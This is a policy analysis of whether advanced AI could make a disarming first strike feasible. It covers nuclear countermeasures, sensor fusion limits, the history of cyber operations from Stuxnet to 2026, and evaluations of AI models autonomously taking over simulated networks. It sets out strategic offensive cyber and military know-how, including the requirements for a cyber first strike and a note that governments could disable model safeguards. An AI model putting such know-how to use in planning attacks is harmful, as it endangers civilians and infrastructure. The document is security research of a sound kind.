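Fearon thinks that nuclear systems must already have substantial air gaps, and that the threat of AI would be a good reason to make them stricter. Some links, such as those to submarines, have to use radio. He suggests protecting these with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. He expects that such links can be made secure, but does not prove it.

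**Decoys.** A state can build vehicles that look and move like missile launchers, or play recordings of submarine noise underwater. Each convincing decoy is another target the attacker has to destroy. If decoys raised the number of targets in the table from 200 to 400, an attacker with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one would have only a 67 per cent chance of destroying them all. The attacker would also need weapons for twice as many targets.

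**Randomisation.** An AI that has studied years of patrols may learn where mobile launchers tend to go. If commanders choose each route by a secret random draw, past patrols no longer help the AI predict the next one. Randomisation doesn't stop the attacker from seeing a launcher once it is on the road.

**Other means of delivery.** A state that no longer trusts its missiles to survive or reach their targets can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia's concern about American missile defence seems to have encouraged it to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. Fearon also mentions weapons hidden on the seabed or in remote orbits, and bombs smuggled into the attacker's own cities. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there.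 If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

These alternatives also weaken the case for a perfect missile defence, because the defender would have to stop torpedoes and smuggled bombs as well as missiles. Stopping the missiles alone would be hard. If one surviving submarine fired 100 warheads, and the defence had an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one got through. The submarine could also release decoys, which generally cost much less than the interceptors wasted on them.

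The countermeasures are also dangerous. Faster-moving launchers have more accidents, a government that fears losing contact with its forces may give junior officers the authority to fire, and a state could lose track of a bomb it had hidden in a foreign city. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could be costly and risky. He doubts that a leader would calmly plan a first strike because AI had improved its chances of success, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

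### Whether a computer can find everything the other side hides

Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. Geist makes the stronger claim that nobody can count on computers to lift the fog of war, however powerful they become, because of limits that computer scientists already understand. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, gives two separate reasons.

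One reason is that the attacker's information may be false. Sensors fail, and enemies plant misleading evidence. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy deceives. The analyst cannot derive that theory from the reports alone, because some of them may be part of the deception.

The other reason is the amount of calculation involved. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture, known as sensor fusion, requires working out which reports refer to the same object. If two satellites each report 20 trucks, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the two lists, yet a standard method finds the best one almost instantly. With three or more lists, the general problem is NP-hard, and no known method is certain to find the best match quickly when the lists are long. More sensors can therefore help an analyst rule out wrong matches while making the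 right one harder to compute.

This second reason is weaker than it first appears, because an NP-hard problem is hard in its worst cases, and typical cases may be easier. Planning the shortest route through many stops is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies routinely plan good routes. Lin applies the same objection to battlefields, arguing that people who know a lot about how launchers operate may have good grounds for thinking that the worst cases will not arise, and that an approximate answer, which takes far less computing, may be good enough. Winter-Levy agrees that the search is very difficult but doubts he would call it computationally intractable.

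Geist's argument can survive part of this objection. A military can position its trucks and decoys to make the search as hard as possible, whereas delivery customers don't choose their addresses to confuse the driver. It is uncertain whether a military could produce anything close to a worst case with real vehicles on real roads. A disarming strike also requires a more complete answer. Finding 95 per cent of a rival's launchers would be a great success in a conventional campaign, but in a disarming strike the other 5 per cent could destroy several cities. The mathematics therefore gives reason to doubt that a search will be perfect, but doesn't prove that it can't be. False information is a more basic problem, because it would remain even if the calculation were easy.

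AI can also produce false information. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report from January 2026 (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues), found that AI may help those who hide as much as those who search. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes "fog of war machines" that would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. They would sometimes deliberately reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Military deception often depended on a few gifted amateurs in the past, and AI could make it routine.

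Geist and Marjory Blumenthal described such machines in War on the Rocks in 2019, before the RAND report. They suggested that a military could add fake features to its genuine signals, so that an enemy trying to train a detector would never get a clean set of real examples. Geist is also one of the report's seven authors, so the report does not independently confirm his book. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) offer some outside support in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. They write that new technologies could make submarines, mobile launchers and bombers easier to track, but could also provide new ways to deceive an adversary and make communications and warning more robust. None of this work measures which effect is larger, and RAND calls its assessment preliminary.

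The hider has one lasting advantage, which Lin emphasises. A state knows its own forces better than its enemy does, so it can simulate an attack on them and test countermeasures, while the attacker has to guess what those are. Such countermeasures have many precedents. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew them lower and used jamming and clouds of reflective strips. When missile defences appeared, designers put several warheads and decoys on each missile.

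### Whether the defender would adapt in time

Countermeasures help only if they are ready before the attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how fast threatened states respond. If they respond too slowly, there may be periods when their deterrents are vulnerable.

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale writes that the Navy could follow almost all Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy says that this never made a splendid first strike possible, but it is a reason not to assume that a superpower will always notice a weakness and correct it promptly.

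Large military programmes move slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI exposed a weakness in the design, the United States could not replace the fleet within a few months. But a country can put nets over roads, build dummy trucks and change patrol routes much faster than it can build a submarine.

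*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) raises a more fundamental challenge. It argues that deterrence has lasted because disarming a rival was too expensive, and that a large lead in AI could make it affordable. If another missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, a rival can defeat missile defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the cost of stopping each missile to $100,000, and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could win by outbuilding its rival. Much of the cost of aerospace equipment is engineering, testing and paperwork, which AI might do. The leader could then afford radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

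Pimpale answers Fearon's point about decoys and extra missiles by arguing that the defender might run out of money before the attacker. This is in some doubt, because his example requires the price of interceptors to fall a hundredfold, while his article forecasts that AI could cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would only make the two sides' costs equal, though his longer study allows for larger reductions. The United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success by his account, so it is very far from having a working shield.

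Pimpale estimates that a state with a big enough lead would need two to five years to build all this. That would be dangerously fast for military procurement, but slow enough for rivals to notice, since they would see thousands of satellites going up. They could put their forces on higher alert, expand their arsenals or interfere with the leader's AI projects. Pimpale replies that the leader would use its better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than rivals could invent new ones.

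A less visible advance might be more dangerous, because a rival might not know that it had to adapt. Winter-Levy notes that a state could use AI to get much more out of intelligence it already collects, without launching a satellite or building anything that a rival could photograph. The attacker would still need to trust an untested system enough to risk its own cities.

### Clever opponents and prepared defences

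Nuclear weapons are only part of the reason major powers are hard to defeat. In a November 2025 essay, Weisiger considers what AGI could do in conventional war if it made better and faster decisions than human commanders.

An AGI's better decisions would help less against an opponent who avoids being predictable. In what game theorists call a mixed strategy, a player chooses among several options at random, in proportions that leave the opponent no sure way to win. If a commander secretly picks one of four equally good routes at random, even the most brilliant enemy will guess correctly only one time in four. Intelligence is still useful, since routes are seldom equally good and a clever commander will see options that others miss. But Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. He gives the example of Germany's defeat of France in 1940.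 The German plan was brilliant, but if the Allies had understood it sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they might have cut off and surrounded the attacking army.

Prepared defences are a physical obstacle. Troops spread out and hide, different kinds of forces protect each other, and units give up ground to gain time. An attacker that gathers enough strength to break through becomes an easy target. An AI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects those losses to remain heavy. He also warns that a newly deployed military AI could have blind spots, which a motivated enemy would look for and exploit.

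Speed is the more promising advantage. Weisiger accepts that an AGI might direct drone swarms that overwhelm local defences, or might make the battlefield almost transparent, and that attacking might then lose its usual difficulty. He expects such success to be hard to sustain, because whatever gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and modern firepower is so intense that no system survives for long. The army with the best AI would therefore need a constant supply of new drones and sensors, and its factory output would limit how much it gained from better decisions.

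Fearon also guesses that defenders may gain more than attackers once both sides have AGI, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find and hit them.

These arguments are weaker than the nuclear one. Random choice and prepared defences make quick victory less likely, but quick victories have happened, including in Weisiger's own example. An attacker in a conventional war can also survive mistakes, because it only needs to destroy enough targets to win, not all of them.

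### Where a one-sided lead could still matter

Fearon's main concession is that AI could greatly help a state's conventional operations, at least in the short run, if it could find and remove every intrusion in the state's own networks while disabling the sensors, communications and computers that its rival's forces depend on. He doesn't know whether such a capability is realistic, or whether a state could acquire it without its rival noticing. He recommends investing in redundant communications and secure control systems even against current technology.

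A temporary failure of command systems does little for an attacker that has to eliminate every nuclear weapon, but a few days of confusion might be enough for an invading army to land and dig in. Fearon's example is Taiwan, where China might try to disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack. American bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. US Army and Marine units are trying to deal with the danger partly by using their own mobile launchers, but *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) treats the survival of those launchers as an open question.

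China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear. In Fearon's auction, the result would depend on how much each side was willing to risk for the island. Nuclear weapons would probably deter either country from trying to conquer the other, but might not deter a limited war that one side expected to win quickly.

If two states' networks are equally exposed, AI could have the opposite effect. Commanders who suspect that an enemy has penetrated their systems cannot be sure that a complicated operation will go as planned. When something fails, they can't tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. Fearon thinks this shared uncertainty could slightly discourage war by making it riskier to start one.

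Some nuclear powers are easier to disarm than others. Fearon's conclusion applies to states that have arranged their forces to survive an attack, and a small arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets to destroy. If there were 20 targets instead of 200, an attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would have an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. A country with few launchers therefore relies more on hiding them well, or on an attacker's unwillingness to risk losing even one city.

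Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others must depend on their conventional defences or on an ally's promise to protect them, and an ally may hesitate to risk its own cities. An attacker can defeat a state without nuclear weapons even if it leaves many of that state's weapons intact. The obstacles Weisiger describes still apply, including the difficulty of controlling a country after defeating its army, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. But the victim could not threaten nuclear retaliation, which most of Fearon's argument depends on.

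## What cyber operations have achieved in past conflicts

States have broken into each other's computers since at least the 1990s, mostly to steal information. A few operations tried to break something or to help an army, and these come closest to testing Mitre's idea of a splendid first cyber strike. To disable a rival's armed forces, an attacker would need all of the following:

- access to most of the systems that the rival's forces depend on, kept up until the day of the attack
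- concealment, so that the rival doesn't find the intruders and throw them out
- an effect that damages those systems or at least stops them from working
- timing, so that they all fail before the first failure can serve as a warning
- duration, because a rival that recovers in an hour has lost little
- forces ready to use the opening, since a rival whose computers fail still has its soldiers and weapons.

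No publicly known operation has met all six requirements against a major power.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software developed mainly by the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The planning took several years and included elaborate simulations (Aanonsen, 2025, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*). The attackers also had to cross an air gap, because the plant's control systems had no internet connection. While the centrifuges were shaking and breaking, operators saw old readings that looked normal, and managers blamed human error.

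Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from international inspectors' reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and had never had more than 8,692 installed. Up to 10 per cent of these machines could fail in an ordinary year, so Albright and colleagues could not be sure that Stuxnet was responsible, though they thought it a reasonable explanation. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months and stayed higher, but it remained far below what the plant should have produced.

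Stuxnet got into an isolated, closely guarded plant at Natanz, stayed hidden and damaged machines there. But it affected only that plant, and Iran could replace the machines. No military attack was planned to exploit the damage, because the United States wanted an alternative to an Israeli air strike. Israel and the United States eventually bombed Natanz in June 2025.

### Ukraine, from two blackouts to a full-scale war

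On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. According to US government investigators, the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. Engineers went to the substations and had switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. On 17 December 2016, another attack cut off power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks.

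The 2015 attackers managed the timing well, but the blackouts in both years were too brief to matter militarily. Russia was already backing an armed rebellion in eastern Ukraine, and neither blackout brought it any known gain there.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces were among the network's users. The attack also affected users outside Ukraine, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of replacement modems.

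This attack came closer than any other known operation to opening a major war with a disabling cyber strike. The attackers had access and surprise, the damage was hard to undo, and an army was ready to take advantage of it. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first called it a huge loss of communications at the very start of the war, but later explained that the military had used the satellite link mainly as a backup. The attack had disabled one of several ways to send orders, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

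Russian hackers tried again in April 2022, attacking a regional power company with a new version of the software from 2016, but Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the attack. Later that year Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, timed a power cut to coincide with missile strikes and then wiped data to add to the damage, according to *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank.

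The largest attack came in December 2023 and took down Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million subscribers, for several days. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been hidden inside the company's network since at least May. The attack cut off more than half the country's population, but the service said it had little effect on the armed forces, which did not rely on civilian mobile networks.

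### Chinese access to American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed hacking group that the company exposed in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies said the group had been inside some American networks for at least five years. Its victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations, some of them on Guam, which has major US bases. Many of the victims had little worth stealing, which is partly why the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies responsibility.

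Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, gave senators a similar account in April 2026. She said that adversaries plant disruptive tools in advance to hold up military deployments and "sow chaos" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). General Joshua Rudd leads US Cyber Command, the military's force for attack and defence in computer networks. He writes in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that the command is still countering Chinese efforts to "burrow into" critical infrastructure. Both officials had reason to stress the threat because they were asking Congress for support, but Microsoft had no military budget to defend when it exposed the group.

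Of all the known cases, Volt Typhoon's access came closest to what a first strike would need, because it was broad and stayed hidden for years. Once it was discovered, defenders learned what to look for. Nobody outside China knows whether the group could have used its access to cause damage everywhere on the same day, or how long repairs would have taken. The known targets were mostly civilian. Disrupting ports and power stations might delay American reinforcements on their way to Taiwan, but it would not disable the forces already there.

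### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026, more than 200 American special forces troops captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas without losing anyone, according to CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*. President Trump said that the city's lights were largely off "due to a certain expertise" of the US military. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reported that former officials and security experts saw signs of a military cyber operation.

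A physical attack may explain the blackout just as well as a cyberattack. Videos show bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three substations, and experts quoted in CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* said this damage alone could have caused the power cuts. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in conflicts, quotes the state power company's statement that an attack "severely damaged" two of the substations. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate, told CyberScoop that only a few areas lost power, for a couple of hours. Experts said this was more typical of physical damage, since an operator can usually reverse a purely digital attack sooner. When CyberScoop published the article, neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that a cyberattack caused the blackout.

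Officials have established less about the role of cyber operations in the raid than headlines suggested. Rudd writes that Cyber Command contributed "cyber effects and intelligence", without saying what the effects were. As Hurel points out at RUSI, the mission depended on disabling air defences, which jamming or bombs could do whether or not the power was on. A few hours of confusion are also enough for helicopters to get in and out of a city, and Venezuela's power grid had been failing for years without being hacked.

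Iran was a larger and better-prepared opponent. Two days after the American and Israeli attack of 28 February, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers", according to Apogee's *Space Cyber Significant Factors in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Caine said their operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively", as quoted in Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) noted that he did not explain what Cyber Command had done.

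Iran nevertheless responded with strikes on US bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. In April, Senator Jack Reed told the Senate Armed Services Committee that US forces had rescued the crew of an F-15 shot down in Iran that month. The disruption did not prevent retaliation or make Iranian airspace safe for the rest of the war, though it may have been severe in the opening hours, when the attackers most needed it.

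The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, is better evidence of what cyber operations contributed. In RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, Hurel describes how the CIA passed on human intelligence about Khamenei's location, Israel used access it already had to Iranian security and traffic cameras, and someone disrupted nearby phone towers so that no warning could reach the bodyguards. Missiles or bombs then killed him. Hurel calls cyber capabilities almost certainly critical for this kind of intelligence work, but not decisive on their own. An article in Lawfare goes slightly further, arguing that in Iran they did more than support the air strikes. Because human intelligence also helped to find Khamenei, it is hard to say how much the cameras contributed.

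The US military's Joint Staff has set up a cell to plan cyber and other non-physical effects into every operation worldwide, according to The Record. This suggests that planners want to use cyber operations in combination with other tools.

### Why a cyber weapon loses its value

*Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) explains that a cyber weapon often works well only once, or until the victim repairs the flaw it relies on, whereas a bomb that destroys one bridge will usually destroy a similar bridge the next day. Once defenders have a copy of a cyber weapon, they can search for it on other networks and share what they learn. Ukraine had studied the software used against Kyiv in 2016 long before the new version arrived in 2022. Some old tools keep working for years against organisations that are slow to install repairs, but an attacker cannot count on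 a rival's most important systems being left unrepaired.

An attacker also gradually loses access even if it doesn't use it, because the rival replaces computers, changes suppliers and updates software for unrelated reasons. Suppose an attacker is inside 100 systems and has a 3 per cent chance of losing each one in any month. If it does nothing, it will have about 69 left after a year. To be ready at any time, it has to regain about three systems a month, and each new break-in risks discovery.

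This makes a cyber first strike awkward to prepare and to threaten. A state can display its missiles, but proving that it can switch off a rival's radar shows the rival what to repair. A small attack early in a crisis may use up the access needed for a larger one later. Hurel makes this point about Caracas, where access to Venezuelan networks may have been more useful for watching the new government than for causing a blackout. The attacker also has a reason to strike early in a crisis, before the tool stops working, and this incentive is dangerous even if the tool would have failed.

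### A supporting tool, or a shortage of skilled people

One explanation for this history is that cyber attack is by nature a supporting tool. Lennart Maschmeyer, as summarised by Aanonsen, argues that an attacker must trade off speed, intensity and control, because improving one tends to make the others worse. Stuxnet was intense and fairly well controlled in its effects, but it took years. The Viasat attack disabled a whole network at once, but it hit German wind farms as well as the Ukrainian army. Hurel adds that once a war has begun, bombing a power station is more certain to work than hacking it.

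Jason Healey, another scholar whom Aanonsen discusses, accepts these difficulties but thinks they hide how much more cyber operations could achieve. Such operations can hit many systems at once, and their effects can add up. He thinks they have looked like minor subversion largely because states haven't been willing to attempt higher-stakes operations.

Another explanation is that there have never been enough people who can do the work. Oesch and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, write that "skill is the weapon" and argue that AI agents could make that skill widely available. Even the richest military is short of skilled people. Cyber Command's main force had 133 teams at the time of *Ten Years In* (Schneider, Goldman and Warner 2020), a review of the command's first decade. At a hearing in April 2026, Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee,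 said that the force's operators were working overtime and that the services were not ready to produce replacements. Sutton told the same hearing that the force had largely reached a basic level of training and now needed mastery. Rudd calls the force too small for the threats it faces.

The retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CyberScoop that the planners of the Caracas raid probably needed months to find their cyber targets and only days to prepare the physical ones. Much of that time goes into working out what a system does and how its software behaves. Mitre's million tireless programmers could study thousands of systems in parallel and replace lost access as fast as it disappeared. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in 2013 that Stuxnet's complexity showed why cyber attack is harder than people think. That argument becomes much weaker if AI can handle the complexity.

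Abundant hacking skill would therefore help most with access and timing. It would help less with concealment, because each additional break-in adds a chance of discovery. If each break-in has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the whole plan, an attacker has about a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden after 10 break-ins, but only 37 per cent after 100. Better AI might lower the risk per break-in, but the overall risk would fall only if the risk per break-in fell faster than the number of break-ins grew. The defender can use AI as well. When Oesch and colleagues trained attacking and defending agents against each other in a simulation, each side could adapt to the other's improvements by retraining. They also warn that an attacker who invents new methods within minutes might not leave the defender time to retrain.

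Extra programmers would help least with making the damage last and taking military advantage of it. They can't stop an engineer from closing a switch by hand, and they don't provide an army to land while the radar is down. The shortage of skill explains fairly well why past attacks were few and narrow. It doesn't explain why Ukraine kept fighting after the attacks on Viasat and Kyivstar, where the attackers had all the skill they needed to get in and do damage. AI would probably make such attacks larger, more frequent and easier to time with missiles, which could be very valuable in a short regional war. Against an opponent with spare radios, manual controls and time to recover, cyberattacks would still only support other forces, unless AI also made it possible to do damage that takes months to repair. Ukraine's older equipment may have helped it recover, and a more automated country might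 take longer.

### What the public cases leave out

Rudd told senators that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before. Almost none of their details are public. The well-known cyber operations are those that somebody discovered or boasted about, and the best sabotage may still look like an ordinary breakdown, as Stuxnet did at first. Failures stay secret too, so it isn't clear whether the public cases make cyber attacks look weaker or stronger than they are.

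States may also be saving their best tools. Former officials told Breaking Defense that they expected Cyber Command to keep some capabilities for particular moments in the Iran war, and the United States and China have strong reason to save more for a war with each other. Even Russia, which had strong motives to use its capabilities in 2022, may have spared some Ukrainian networks because it expected to be running the country within days.

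No attacker in these cases is known to have had AI far ahead of the defender's. Cyber Command was using AI in operations by 2026, but the United States outmatched Venezuela and Iran in so many other ways that it would be hard to tell from its victories there how much the AI added.

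## What tests and flaw counts show about AI in cyber attack and defence

Past cyber operations were few and narrow partly because skilled people were scarce, so it matters how much of their work AI can now do. Evaluators measured this repeatedly in 2026, and models passed even the hardest new test the first time they took it. These tests measure what a model can do to a single network or program. Counts of flaws in real software are better evidence of whether defenders are keeping up.

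### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. A model passes if it takes over the network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that result in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had also completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done. On both ranges, the models started with access to the network.

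AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range follows many of the practices experts recommend for protecting a network and, unlike earlier ranges, has no weak route planted for models to find.

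| Range | Defences | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, nobody watching | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak, nobody watching | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak, nobody watching | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong, nobody watching | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Strong, nobody watching | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
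| Zero Energy | Strong, nobody watching | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. At that price, attacking 10,000 similar networks would cost about $1.7 million, which almost any state could afford. The shortage of skilled attackers may be nearly over for networks of this kind.

The conditions were still much easier than in a war. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The safeguards matter little here, because a government with its own model could switch them off. The lack of a security team matters far more, because an attacker preparing a first strike has to stay hidden until the strike begins. According to AISI's July description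 of its earlier ranges, models were not penalised for setting off alerts, so success there doesn't show that they can avoid detection.

Twelve wins out of twelve is also limited evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded nine times in ten would win twelve in a row more than a quarter of the time. A criminal could accept that uncertainty, but an attacker who had to disable 200 systems at once could not. To be reasonably confident of a 99.9 per cent success rate, evaluators would need about 3,000 successes without a failure, on targets much more varied than a single range.

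The speed of the improvement is harder to dismiss. AISI estimates how long a cyber task each model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was estimated to succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given a fixed computing budget. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, a rate that would have brought it to about 40 minutes by April. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had timed only a few attempts at them by human experts, but the tasks were clearly too easy to show the limit of Mythos Preview's ability.

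### Tests on real software

A simulated network contains only what its builders thought of. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also sets them challenges on real software and hardware, including finding flaws unknown to the manufacturer. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra may have done better on hard challenges than on medium ones because there were too few of each to give reliable rates, or because what is difficult for people is only a rough guide to what is difficult for AI.

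These results qualify those from Zero Energy. The model that took over a well-protected simulated company in every attempt failed most of the medium and hard challenges on real products. A rival's most important military systems are probably closer to the top category than to the bottom one, though no public test includes such a system.

OpenAI's tests show a similar contrast. SecurityWeek reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score may have dropped partly because Astra was familiar with the older, much-discussed flaws, although the recent flaws may also have been harder. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws by itself during testing. OpenAI rates Astra's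 cyber ability as "Critical", and AISI said the Zero Energy results support this rating.

Anthropic releases its strongest recent models as Mythos and, with additional safeguards, as Fable. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that it scored far above the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its cyber tests. The big jump therefore seems to have come with Mythos Preview, followed by more gradual improvement. OpenAI's jump came later, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A government that judged the danger by one company's progress could have been badly surprised by the other's.

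Neither company has held the lead alone for long. On AISI's expert-level tasks in the spring, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced models. AISI found in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed, but warned that this doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

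A cyber lead of a few months is valuable only if the defender cannot fix its weak points in that time. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, releasing Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

### How many flaws, and how many fixes

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published in 2026. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI.

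Researchers and companies published vulnerabilities much faster in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, recorded 57,883 in the first eight months of the year, or about 7,200 a month. If its count is comparable with CVE.ICU's, nearly 40,000 more followed in about ten weeks, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. Some of the growth over the years comes from record-keeping, because more organisations can now issue official entries.

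VulnCheck says that attackers have used about 1.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities, and that this share has stayed steady. Because the total has doubled, that share amounts to about 1,400 flaws in 2026, compared with roughly 670 if the same share applied in 2025. This comparison is rough, and Zero Day Clock refuses to divide one count by the other because changes in who files entries affect the total without affecting the attacks. For flaws that AI discovered, VulnCheck's figure was about 1 per cent in July, according to Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

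The low share suggests that most flaws are hard to use or not worth the trouble to criminals. But it is poor evidence about a first strike, because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and a state saving a flaw for a war would avoid using it until then.

Some defenders are fixing flaws unusually fast. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in a month.

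Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI looks much worse. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a critical review in which VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4.3 per cent of these 5,083 flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

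Of the other 96 per cent, some reports may have been only days old, some may turn out to be duplicates or minor faults, and maintainers may have repaired some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, so the low figure doesn't show that maintainers ignored the rest. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 published vulnerabilities, about twice the number marked as fixed, so either the ledger runs behind or the two counts cover different things. But the 4.3 per cent figure also overstates how well users are protected, because a flaw counts as fixed once a repair exists, even if many users haven't installed it.

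The ledger shows that a single company could report flaws much faster than maintainers recorded fixes, even when it was trying to help. Large firms can put staff and AI to work on their own products, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who must check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else.

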